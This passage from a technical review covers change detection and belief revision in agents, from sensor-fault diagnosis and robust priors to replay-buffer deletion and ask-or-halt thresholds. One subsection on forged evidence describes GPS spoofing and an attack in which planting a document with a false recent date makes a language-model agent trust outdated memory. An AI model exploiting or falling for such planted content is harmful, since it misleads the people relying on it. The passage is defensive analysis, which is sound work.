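| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 4 |
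| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | not reported |

Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent an engaged person. This gave a human score of 90.2% over all three tasks. On a task marked right or wrong, the human score is full marks even if only five of the twenty people succeed. Each model had one attempt per problem. The gap between an average participant and the models is therefore smaller than the reported scores suggest, by an unknown amount.

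The models' low scores on change detection look even worse given that the scoring rule rewards very late answers. An answer earns full marks if it names the exact step of the change or the step before, and nothing if it names an earlier step. Late answers lose marks gradually, but by the published formula even an extremely late one earns about 20%. A program that pressed keys at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. If it then named the last step, it would score at least 16%, more than three of the six models did. Qwen3-235B's average of 7.7% means that over 60% of its attempts scored zero, because it either raised a false alarm or never gave a valid answer.

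People used resets in every world and tended to repeat much the same actions before and after each one. This works as a controlled experiment, because changing only one action shows what that action does. Among the five models from 2025, those that explored more worlds without using a reset mostly did worse at detecting changes. With only five models, this could easily be a coincidence, and Warrier and colleagues point out that only an experiment that varied the use of resets could show whether resets improve learning.

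Waiting is just as informative, but the models rarely did that either. In one world, a blue square could move by itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from exploring this world list many key presses but no attempt to wait, and they record as confirmed that the left key moves the square to the right. In the test phase, the square moved without a key press. An agent that starts with a mistaken rule like this cannot reliably tell when the world has changed. Warrier and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised that new observations contradicted their rules but still used the old rules, especially in the prediction task.

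Claude Opus 4.6 raised the best overall score from 27.5% to 39.9%, with large gains in prediction and planning, but it scored 2.4 points below o3 on change detection. That gap means little with one attempt at each of 43 problems. The lack of any visible improvement is more notable, because a model that predicts and plans better might be expected to notice sooner when its predictions fail.

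## Deciding whether the world, the sensor or the model is at fault

Suppose a warehouse robot's map and position estimate imply that the rack ahead is 2 metres away, but its laser measures 2.6 metres. Someone may have pushed the rack back, in which case the robot should update its map. The laser may be reading 60 cm too long, in which case the robot should ignore the reading. Or the robot could be 60 cm further back than it calculated, in which case the map and laser are both right and it should correct only its position estimate. Each response does harm if the cause is something else. For example, a robot that ignores its laser reading when the rack has moved keeps an outdated map.

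The error is 60 cm in all three cases, so its size doesn't indicate the cause. Checking the data model before the prior doesn't reveal a constant error in the laser or a slipped camera.

An agent can also go wrong if the true cause is not among the explanations it considers. In a standard model, a hidden value takes a random step each time, and each reading of it includes noise. If the steps and the noise have equal variance, the best estimate moves 62% of the way towards each new reading. Quadrupling only the variance of the steps raises this to 83%, while quadrupling only that of the noise lowers it to 39%. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a study of human learning, simulates learners that lack one of the two explanations. Learners with no noise in their model treated it as change, so they learned faster as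 the noise grew, when they should have slowed down. Those with no change in their model learned more slowly as the world became more changeable, when they should have sped up.

### Leaving out one source at a time

If the robot also has a camera that puts the rack at 2.6 metres, it has three estimates of the same distance. Statisticians who combine many studies of one disease face a similar problem, and *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) describes a method for it called *node-splitting*. The analyst divides the evidence about a quantity θ into two independent groups, estimates θ separately from each, and examines the difference δ between the two estimates. If the distribution of δ is symmetric with a single peak, the conflict measure is

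c = 2 × min[ P(δ > 0), P(δ < 0) ]

A value near 0 means that the groups disagree.

Suppose each of the robot's three estimates has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Comparing the map's prediction with the average of the two sensors gives a *c* of about one in a million. Comparing either the laser or the camera with the average of the other two estimates gives 0.014. All three values are below 0.05 because the odd estimate shifts the average of any pair that includes it. The robot should therefore look for the source whose removal lets the others agree, which here is the map's prediction. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a general version of this rule, *consistency-based diagnosis*, which looks for a minimal set of components that would explain the contradiction if they were faulty. The method needs a description of how each part behaves when it works, but no list of the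 ways it can fail.

This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the sources' errors are independent. If the laser and the camera share a bracket and the bracket slips, their readings will agree and both be wrong. The map's prediction also depends on the robot's position estimate, so the comparison cannot distinguish a moved rack from an error in that estimate.

The 2013 paper includes a real example of the same difficulty. It combines 12 sources of data on HIV among women at prenatal clinics, and node-splitting shows that two of them conflict with the rest. One source puts the share of women who inject drugs at 1.4% (12 of 882), and the other puts HIV prevalence among such women at 2.1% (10 of 473). The product of these figures implies that women who inject drugs account for about 59% of infections among women born outside sub-Saharan Africa. The data on virus types, which cover only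 31 infections, imply about 5%. The remaining sources depend on the two suspect figures almost entirely through their product, so one wrong figure would make both look wrong.

Node-splitting therefore shows where to investigate but not what went wrong. It also takes a lot of computation in large models, since each split requires another run, and testing every possible split produces false alarms. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* describes a method meant to identify the kind of conflict as well. The method adds a parameter to the prior for each kind of departure the analyst suspects, then measures how strongly the data support changing that parameter. A robot could use one parameter for a bias in all its distance readings and another for the movement of a single rack.

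### Switching off surprising sensors

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, attributes surprise to faulty sensors. The agent computes the world model's surprise from each sensor alone, then switches sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. For six sensors, this takes about 12 evaluations instead of the 63 needed to try every combination. A missing input also raises surprise, so the agent has to train with random sensors switched off.

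In simulated driving, this agent scored higher than the alternatives when up to five sensors failed, although the researchers always left at least one sensor intact. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also covers agents with a single sensor. Such an agent rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average. If a cleaned-up version passes, the agent uses that. Otherwise it acts on the world model's own prediction until an acceptable image arrives. A similar rule raised the output quality of the video model Cosmos from 0.755 to 0.810 when noise affected 75% of its input.

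Two ways of deciding which images to reject were also compared: surprise, and a classifier trained to recognise one type of noise. With 75% of the driving images affected, the classifier scored 572 on the noise it had learned, compared with 242 for surprise. On glare, the classifier scored −578 and surprise scored 100. The scores varied widely between runs, but they suggest that surprise is attractive because nobody has to predict how a sensor will fail.

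The same rule can make the agent reject true evidence that the world has changed, because it minimises surprise by keeping the sensors that agree best with the old model. If only the laser covers the moved rack, the laser becomes the most surprising sensor and the agent switches it off, while a camera that faces the other way stays on because nothing in its view has changed. The single-sensor rule doesn't use the agent's history to assess each image, so an agent using it would probably accept an image of an unexpectedly closed door of a familiar type but might well reject one of the first bulldozer it encounters.

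An appendix to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests changes to Crafter, a simple survival game, and treats them as noise. In one test all the grass turned yellow, and in another some cows attacked the player. Ignoring surprising inputs appeared to help in both. That makes sense for the grass, which changed only in colour. The cows, however, had become dangerous. An agent that filters out the evidence may play more steadily, but it cannot learn to avoid them. A safer rule would reject a sensor only when another sensor covering the same place contradicts it.

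### Waiting to see whether the error lasts

A robot arm's predictions fail when someone bumps it or when it picks up a heavy object. The effect of the bump soon passes, while the extra weight stays until the arm puts the object down. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) uses this difference to decide what a world model should learn. Its model keeps its trained networks fixed and corrects their predictions with two running memories of recent errors. The fast memory shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every step, so about a tenth of a bump's effect on it remains after ten steps. The slow memory does not shrink. Each new error moves it, by less when the errors are noisy, and a lasting error keeps pushing it in the same direction.

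In simulations of two robot arms and a one-legged robot, the slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it. After a passing disturbance, it moved no further than before. The model then predicted the next 40 steps, or two seconds, without new observations. Its average error was 16% to 34% below that of the best of ten competing models in simulation, and at least 13% below on recorded drone flights with engine or control-surface faults. Removing the fast correction mainly made the first predicted step less accurate, while removing the slow one mainly affected the last. This is good evidence that the two memories serve different functions.

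These figures are averages, so they do not show how often the model would classify a single event correctly. Zhang and colleagues also reset both memories before each stretch of 64 observed steps, so "lasting" here means lasting a few seconds. An afternoon's road closure lasts far longer, but a city's map should probably not treat it as permanent.

The order of the errors can also help distinguish change from noise when both are continuous. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that a changing world makes successive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. After a real change, the next reading tends to stay near the new value, whereas after a noisy reading it tends to return towards the old one. The model in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* estimates the amounts of change and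 noise together, instead of fixing one and attributing everything else to the other.

An agent can't distinguish between lasting causes by waiting to see whether the error persists. A bent sensor mount, a moved rack and an uncorrected position error can each produce the same 60 cm error tomorrow.

### Estimating position and change together

The robot can often tell a position error from a moved object by checking other objects in view. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of having lost its position, and each rack has an independent 5% chance of having moved. If five racks ahead all seem 60 cm too far away, a single position error would explain all five readings. Five separate moves are about 32,000 times less likely, even before accounting for the racks all having moved the same distance. If only one rack seems out of place, a position error wouldn't explain why the other four seem to be where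 they should be.

A robot needs to know its position to judge which objects have moved, but it needs unmoved objects to find that position. *POV-SLAM* (Qian, Chatrath and colleagues, 2023) solves for both by alternating between two steps. Starting from a rough position, the program calculates how likely each object is to have stayed in place, using the stationarity scores from the group's earlier system, POCD. It then looks for the robot and object positions that best fit the measurements, giving less weight to objects that seem to have moved. The program repeats both steps because the improved position gives better probabilities for the objects.

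In a two-dimensional simulation, six of ten objects had moved, yet the program found the robot's position after six rounds on the first frame. It succeeded because the four unmoved objects were all consistent with the same position, while the other six had moved in different ways. If all six had moved equally far in the same direction, the program would have treated them as stationary and concluded that the other four had moved. Qian and colleagues do not consider this a concern, because the measurements cannot distinguish the two explanations. It is still a problem in practice, because people do move whole rows of shelves together. The robot would then need a source of position information that doesn't depend on the shelves, such as a fixed beacon.

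The real test used recordings of one warehouse route made four months apart. The comparison system, ORB-SLAM3, assumes that the world is static.

| Average position error | POV-SLAM | ORB-SLAM3 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, before the changes | 0.26 m | 0.14 m |
| Second pass, after the changes | 0.46 m | 0.89 m |

Allowing for change halved the error after the warehouse changed but nearly doubled it before then. Both figures come from a single route, which is too little to show how typical they are.

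Ignoring every object that might have moved can be even worse. In a simulated room with 17 boxes and no fixed background, six boxes moved between passes. A method that discarded exactly those six had an average error of 0.41 metres, compared with 0.14 for ORB-SLAM3 and 0.10 for POV-SLAM, probably because it had too few landmarks left in some places.

### Acting to separate the explanations

An agent can choose an action whose result depends on the cause, rather than wait for informative evidence. The table shows what a robot with only a laser would find in the opening example, assuming nothing else has moved and any laser fault is the same in every direction.

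| Test | The rack moved back | The laser reads 60 cm too long | The robot is 60 cm too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the same rack again | 60 cm too long | 60 cm too long | 60 cm too long |
| Measure another rack ahead | As mapped | 60 cm too long | 60 cm too long |
| Turn round and measure the wall behind | As mapped | 60 cm too long | 60 cm too short |

The expected value of a test is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the cause:

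H(cause) − E[ H(cause | result) ]

Here H is the entropy, which is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits when three causes are equally likely. Measuring the same rack again provides no information. Measuring another rack provides 0.92 bits, and turning round provides all 1.58 bits because each cause then predicts a different result.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a space robot that navigates by camera. The robot's software works out which reliability tests should fail under each suspected fault and compares these predictions with the tests that did fail. It then turns the robot to views that help distinguish between a damaged sensor, a moving scene and poor viewing conditions. Acting at random may not be enough, because *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) shows that some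 sequences of commands cannot separate two faults even though the faults make the machine behave differently.

Language-model agents don't reliably choose the most informative test. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosing a simulated appliance chose actions likely to support their current hypothesis in roughly half of all turns. They looked for contrary evidence more often when they began with high uncertainty. The share of supporting actions is only a rough measure of poor testing, because an action that could confirm a hypothesis is still informative if a negative result would rule it out, and because another language model classified the actions.

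An agent cannot tell some causes apart, whatever it does. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) looks for faults by tracking how strongly each motor or pump affects a machine. If the effect of one pump changes, an engineer knows to inspect that pump and the parts connected to it. But a damaged pump and increased resistance in the hydraulic line can look the same in the data, and an engineer has to physically inspect the machine to distinguish them. The method also reports "not determined" when it has too little data, which is better than naming the most likely part.

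### When the evidence is forged

Misleading evidence can come from faults, but someone can also forge it to make an agent give up a correct model. The agent is then safer keeping that model. An agent that abandons its model after one or two surprises is easy to deceive.

A well-documented case from aviation is *GPS spoofing*, the transmission of false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and operators, reports that spoofing affected an average of 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, explains that civil flights are affected because they pass over or near conflict zones, not because anyone is targeting them directly.

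Pilots could check the satellite position against the aircraft's inertial system, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own motion, but this check is independent only if the inertial system doesn't accept corrections from GPS. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes advice that inertial systems provide updates that forgers cannot fake in the same way, and that ground beacons offer a further check. But TechSpot's *Commercial aircraft navigation systems compromised by spoofing attacks* reports OPSGROUP's finding that spoofing had also disabled inertial systems, which should have worked on their own. The crew of an Embraer business jet flying from Europe to Dubai lost both GPS units and then found that the inertial system had failed too.

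Text can similarly deceive a language-model agent. In Hu and Ramachandran's 2026 tests of agent memory, a false recent date was usually enough to make the largest model trust an outdated note. Anyone able to plant a document could exploit this weakness, because they can also choose the date written on it.

*Authentication* solves part of this problem. A digital signature lets the agent verify who issued a signal or document and that nobody has altered it since. The agent can also use the time its own software received a document instead of a date in the text. Neither measure shows that the content is true. A surveyor's signature on a map remains valid after the roads it shows have changed, and a trusted source can pass on someone else's forgery.

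*Independent corroboration* makes deception harder because a forger has to control several sources at once. The agent therefore has to count separate origins rather than documents. Two notices that a corridor has closed count as one if the same person forged both, just as repeated alarms from one car do little to confirm that a road has changed. An agent can also be too distrustful, as Gemini 3 was when it treated correct evidence of the date as a trick.

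*Limits on how fast belief may move* restrict the damage that any one source can do. Some limits come from physics. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 250 metres in a second, so if its reported position jumps by 50 km in that time, either the new position or the previous one is wrong. For documents, a designer could let each source multiply the odds of a change by at most ten, however convincing it looks. An agent that starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its map is right would then need at least four independent sources to make a change 91% likely. The limit slows the agent's response to true reports as much as to false ones, and a deception that builds up slowly can stay within it. The designer can limit only what the agent records as fact, so that a single report of a missing bridge still makes a robot slow down.

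## How far to discount the old model and what to throw away

Once an agent has traced an error to its reference model, it has to decide how much of that model to keep. With some priors, ordinary Bayesian updating already discounts the old model to some extent, because the prior has less influence the further the data are from it.

### Why a normal prior compromises and a heavy-tailed one doesn't

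Suppose again that a robot's prior for the displacement θ of a wall is centred at 0, and that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The most likely displacement is where the pull of the reading balances the pull of the prior, where "pull" means the slope of the logarithm of the density. For a normal prior with standard deviation σ<sub>0</sub>, the pull is θ/σ<sub>0</sub>². This grows in proportion to distance, so the estimate is always the same fraction of the way to the reading. With σ<sub>0</sub> = 1 cm, that fraction is one half, and a reading of 10 cm gives an estimate of 5 cm.

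Student's t-distribution has *heavy tails*, which means that its density falls off more slowly far from the centre. With ν degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, its pull is

(ν + 1) θ / (ν + θ²)

With ν = 4, this peaks at 1.25 when θ is 2, then falls towards zero. After a reading of 10, the most likely displacement is 9.5.

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) shows that a t prior works well when the old belief is centred on the wrong value, though it always keeps a slight influence. It fails when the old belief is extremely narrow. If the t prior has a scale of 0.01 cm and the reading is 5, more than 99% of the posterior stays within a millimetre of the map, because even heavy tails contain almost no probability that far out. Gagnon proposes a density that matches the normal in the middle and has tails that never fall.

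Gagnon assumes that the data model is right and the data are trustworthy, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. An agent often has reason to doubt it. By choosing whether the prior or the data model has heavy tails, the designer decides in advance which source the agent will believe when the two conflict. With a heavy-tailed prior, a robot whose camera has slipped in its mount will accept a false position for a wall. If the data model has the heavy tails instead, the robot will ignore the reading and keep its map, even when the wall really has moved.

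### Reserving some belief for a changed world

Clinical trials use a prior that explicitly states the doubt about old information. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that mainly affects the spine. Eight earlier trials with 533 patients had shown how often patients improve on a placebo. The researchers turned this into a prior with about as much information as data from 43 patients, so the new trial needed only six people on the placebo, one of whom improved.

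If five of the six had improved, that prior would still have put the placebo's success rate at 33%. A *robust mixture prior* guards against this by combining the old belief with a vague one:

p(θ) = (1 − w) p<sub>old</sub>(θ) + w p<sub>vague</sub>(θ)

Weber and colleagues interpret the reserved weight w as the probability that the old information is irrelevant to the new case. With w = 0.1 and a vague part that treats all success rates as equally likely, the estimate after five improvements would have been 61%.

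For the wall, let the confident part be normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 90%. The vague part has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 10%, and both have their centre at 0. A reading y shifts the weights according to how well each part predicted it. The odds in favour of the confident part become

9 × √(101/2) × exp(−y²/4 + y²/202)

Here 9 is the prior odds, and 2 and 101 are the variances of the readings that the two parts predict.

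| Reading | Weight on the confident part afterwards | Estimated displacement | Estimate from the confident part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 4.65 | 2.50 |
| 10 | below 10<sup>−8</sup> | 9.90 | 5.00 |

The map keeps most of its influence up to a reading of about 3, even though the check for prior-data conflict would already flag that reading at the 0.05 level. By a reading of 5, the map has lost nearly all of its influence, and the agent needs no alarm or threshold for this to happen.

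The posterior mean can still mislead when the map and the sensor disagree moderately. If the confident part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reading is 3, the posterior splits almost evenly between a narrow peak at the mapped position and a broad one near 3. Its mean is 1.4, which neither the map nor the sensor supports. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, regard two strong peaks as a sign that the conflict remains unresolved. A robot would do better to take another reading than to plan with the mean.

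### How much to reserve

The most natural choice for w is the agent's estimate of the chance that the world has changed. A robot with a persistence estimate for an object already has this estimate. For changes that nobody has seen before, the agent has no record from which to estimate that chance.

The result is not very sensitive to w. In the wall example, the two parts have equal weight after a reading of 4.1. If the designer reserves 1%, this happens at 5.2, and if the designer reserves 50%, at 2.8. A reserve of exactly zero is the exception, because no reading can change it.

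*Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* (2025) notes that the weight w should in theory express a belief, but that trial designers often set it to obtain good error rates. For example, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that a designer can choose the weight to cap the worst-case false positive rate. This choice is easier to defend to a regulator, but the weight no longer measures how likely the old information is to be irrelevant.

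The data can also set the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a rule that reserves the smallest weight for which the data no longer conflict with the mixture at the 0.05 level. In the wall example, the rule would reserve 6.6% for a reading of 4. It would reserve nothing for a reading of 2.7, and the robot would compromise exactly as it would with a plain normal prior. The rule uses the same reading twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it.

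The agent needs to renew the reserve, whatever its size. After 100 readings that average 0, Bayes' rule has narrowed both parts of the mixture to a standard deviation of about 0.1 around 0. If the wall then moves, neither part covers its new position. The agent can add a new vague part at regular intervals, much as Adams and MacKay's algorithm allows a new run to begin at every step.

### How wide to make the vague part

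Making the vague part too wide can leave too much weight on the confident part. After a reading of 5, the confident part keeps a weight of 0.92 if the vague part has a standard deviation of 1,000, compared with 0.12 with a standard deviation of 10. The wider vague part spreads its probability so thinly that it gives hardly any to readings near 5, so the confident part predicts that reading better despite being far off. Statisticians call this *Lindley's paradox*.

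A common compromise is the *unit-information prior*, a vague part that carries as much information as one observation. The worked example follows this rule if all its distances are divided by ten. The map then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot averages 100 readings. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1, as does the vague part. The confident part's weight falls to 0.88 after an average of 0.3, to 0.56 after 0.4, and to 0.12 after 0.5.

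Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, object that such a vague part is not vague enough under extreme conflict. It still pulls the estimate towards its centre, and the pull grows as the new data move further from that centre. In a trial with a small placebo group, this can push the chance of approving a useless drug towards 100% as the placebo results rise further above the old ones. Weru and colleagues find that a poorly chosen centre can also severely damage both tests and estimates.

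Ratta and colleagues recommend a wide vague part, provided the designer chooses its width and weight together. In the wall example, a vague part with a standard deviation of 1,000 behaves almost exactly like the original one if the confident part starts with 8.3% of the weight instead of 90%. The confident part's weight after readings of 3, 4 and 5 is then 0.87, 0.54 and 0.11. This removes the unwanted pull, but the robot doesn't believe its map is probably wrong, so the 8.3% weight has become a tuning parameter.

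An agent can keep a class of priors and update each one, as *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* does. After a reading of 5, the confident prior gives an estimate of 2.5 and the vague one gives 4.95. If the agent would take the same route with either estimate, it doesn't need to choose between the priors.

### Deleting old experience

A learned world model keeps what it learned from the old world in its network weights and in its *replay buffer*, the store of past experience on which it keeps training, so there is no single prior that a designer can widen. If the buffer holds both old and new experience, the same movement appears with two outcomes, and training can push the model towards a compromise between them, much as a normal prior does.

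In September 2026, Yang compared three responses to a sudden change. A DreamerV3 agent learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, filling its buffer with about 150,000 steps of experience. Yang then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. One copy of the agent kept training on its whole buffer. Another kept only its latest 10,000 steps, so within about 10,000 more frames all its training data came from the changed world. A third kept its data but reset the part of the model that predicts what happens next. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode).

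| Change and period | Kept all data | Deleted old data | Reset the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors halved, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motors halved, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 467 | 440 |

Deleting the data gave the fastest recovery. The reset agent had to relearn how the body moves from scratch, and under doubled gravity it did worse at first than the agent that kept all its data. It later caught up, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs. The agent that kept all its data never recovered. After 30,000 frames, only about a sixth of its buffer would have come from the changed world, assuming one stored step per frame.

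After a milder change, with gravity 1.5 times its normal strength, the agent that kept its old data did better this time than the one that deleted it, because most of that data was still accurate enough to be useful. Its return recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the other agent's return levelled off at about 716.

In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. When the CUSUM detector triggered the response instead, its alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, and the agent recovered just as well. But all the results come from one simulated task, and the three random seeds for each change started from the same trained agent, so the variation in recovery between seeds doesn't include differences between trained agents. Yang did not test gradual change, or a buffer that gives recent experience more weight without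 deleting the rest. Even the best responses reached only about half the original return within 90,000 frames, perhaps partly because walking under doubled gravity is harder.

### Correcting one number

When a model consists of separate, named parts, an agent may be able to repair one part without changing the rest. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, an agent that plans with explicit equations. Its model of a cart balancing a pole has separate entries for quantities such as gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's length.

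When observations differ too much from the plan, HYDRA searches for a correction to its model. Each edit raises or lowers one entry in the model by a fixed step. HYDRA replays its last plan with the edited model and measures how far the result is from what happened. The search favors repairs with few edits and stops when the mismatch falls below a threshold.

In one test, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier. HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error, needed 300 episodes to reach 40%. One of HYDRA's repairs changed the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10 and left everything else unchanged, which is correct and easy for an engineer to check.

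HYDRA also corrected a model that was too pessimistic. When felled trees began to yield more logs in a Minecraft task, the agent updated the yield in its model after one episode and raised its score from about 10,000 to 15,000. It could notice the change because its usual plan already included felling trees, unlike the agent in Sutton's maze, which never went near the shortcut.

The method relies on the designer to list the entries that might change, and it assumes that each change has a single cause. In a version of the game Angry Birds, the agent took about 21 episodes to recover from stronger gravity, even though the list had only three entries. The agent can also choose the wrong repair when it has evidence from only one episode. When the cart's motor became four times as strong, some of HYDRA's first repairs were wrong, and it corrected them after further episodes. If nothing on the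 list can explain the errors, the search cannot find a correct repair.

### Keeping a model for each condition

Deleting the old model is wasteful if the old condition is likely to return. MBCD, the method in Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva's *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2021), instead keeps a separate dynamics model, data store and policy for each condition. A version of CUSUM continually compares how well each stored model predicts the latest observations. If another model fits clearly better than the current one, the agent switches to it. If none fits, the agent starts a new model with an empty data store and a copy of the current policy.

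Alegre and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that faced damaged joints, headwinds and new target speeds. When a condition first appeared, performance dropped about as much with the bank of models as with a single model. When a condition returned, the agent recognised it within a few steps and immediately performed almost as well as possible. The agent never made a separate model for wind, because wind barely changed how the robot moved.

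The bank needs time in each condition before it can recognise another, because a half-trained model predicts badly whether or not the world has changed. Each new model also starts without the old data, even when most of that data still applies. Yang's reset agent imitated this step and performed worse in the first 30,000 frames as a result. However, that test contained only one change and the old condition never came back, so it couldn't show the benefit of keeping old models.

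### Retraining on the job

Domberg and Schildbach took the opposite approach in March 2026. After an alarm, their agent retrains its single world model and policy using only data collected since the change. It stops retraining when its reward, its prediction errors and several internal training signals have all settled.

A simulated walking figure with a weakened joint recovered in under 10,000 steps, or about two minutes. A simulated four-legged robot whose right hind leg had slowed to a third of its speed walked steadily again after about four minutes on average, though one run never stabilized and the program ended it. The physical model car took about 8 minutes to drive stably after moving from the simulator, and over half an hour to match its simulated reward. In the meantime it drove too close to the walls and crashed.

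Domberg and Schildbach did not compare their method with retraining on old and new data together, so their results don't show whether leaving out the old data helped. They accept that the agent may lose old skills, because anything it once learned could become false. When they put socks on the car's rear wheels, for example, the car learned to drive more slowly. If someone took the socks off, it would have to learn to drive fast again, whereas an agent with a bank of models could switch back to an earlier one.

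### What decides between keeping, discounting and deleting

How far to discount a model depends more on how much its error harms the task than on the size of the error. Doubling gravity cut the return of Yang's walking agent to less than a third, but HYDRA balanced its pole under doubled gravity with no noticeable loss and did not repair its model. An agent can leave a harmless error like this in its model, at least until its task changes.

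If the error matters, the choice depends on how misleading the old data are compared with how uncertain the new data are. Suppose a wall has moved, and a robot has 900 readings of its position from before the move and 100 from after, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of three estimates of the wall's new position, for different distances moved.

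| Wall moved by | All 1,000 readings equally | New readings only | Best weighting | Weight on the old average in the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cm | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 73% |
| 0.1 cm | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 47% |
| 0.3 cm | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 1 cm | 0.901 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1% |

Discounting helps most when the distance the wall has moved is about equal to the uncertainty in the new average, which here is 0.1 cm. If the wall has moved much less than that, the robot may as well keep everything, and if it has moved much more, the robot can drop the old readings without loss. The same reasoning may explain why deletion helped Yang's agent under doubled gravity but hurt it after the milder change. As new data accumulate, the new average becomes more certain and the best weight on the old data falls, so it may be better for an agent to discount the old data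 first and delete them later.

The best weight depends on the size of the change, which the agent has to estimate from the same few observations. As a rough guide, Yang's figures show that deletion raised return by about 200 points after the severe change and lowered it by about 180 after the mild one. On those figures, an agent that can't tell which change it faces should delete only if it thinks a severe change is at least about as likely as a mild one.

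The agent can also postpone deciding whether to discard its old data. If it has enough computing power, it can train one copy of its model with the old data and one without, and see which predicts the next observations better. This requires keeping the old data, but the agent can stop training on them without erasing them. An archived copy also helps if the alarm was false or the old conditions return. The archive should record when and under what conditions the agent collected each part, because otherwise the agent can't tell which parts apply when a condition returns.

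## When to ask for help and when to stop

An agent often has to act before it has the time or new data it needs to correct its model. It can keep using the model it has, let a person decide, or stop.

Suppose a delivery robot's map shows a footbridge on its route, and let p be the probability that the map is out of date there. Continuing costs 100 in damage if the map is out of date. Asking a remote operator costs 2 for the operator's time, plus another 20 if the map is out of date, because the robot may come to harm while it waits in a place that only the map marks as safe. Halting costs 10 either way, because someone has to collect the robot. The expected costs are therefore 100p for continuing, 2 + 20p for asking and 10 for halting.

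Continuing has the lowest expected loss when 100p is less than 2 + 20p, which is when p is below 0.025. Asking has the lowest expected loss from there up to p = 0.4, where 2 + 20p reaches 10. Above 0.4, the robot should halt.

The agent can take p from its persistence estimate for an object, or from the weight a mixture prior puts on its vague component after a reading. With the losses above, a car with the hypothetical 99% map detector should continue after one alarm (p = 0.005), ask for help after two independent alarms (p = 0.35) and halt after three (p = 0.98).

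The thresholds move when the costs change.

| Situation | Continuing | Asking | Halting | Continue below | Halt above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100p | 2 + 20p | 10 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| The action cannot be undone | 1,000p | 2 + 20p | 10 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Help is slow | 100p | 2 + 60p | 10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Help is very slow | 100p | 2 + 90p | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stopping is dangerous | 100p | 2 + 20p | 30 | 0.025 | never |

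If the action cannot be undone, a single alarm from the map detector is enough reason to ask. Slow help narrows the range of p in which asking is the best choice, at both the low and high ends. When p is 0.1, continuing and halting both have an expected loss of 10, so if asking has a higher expected loss at that point, it is not the best choice at any p. In the last row, the expected loss from asking is at most 22, so asking is always better than halting.

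### Chow's rule and the value of another look

The engineer C. K. Chow published a simpler version of this calculation in 1970, for classification programs that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c. If p is now the probability that the correct label is "yes", answering "yes" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is less than c only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the full rule, in which the program answers "yes" when p is above 1 − c, answers "no" when p is below c, and refuses in between. The penalty for refusing has to be less than 0.5, since otherwise choosing the more likely label is always at least as good.

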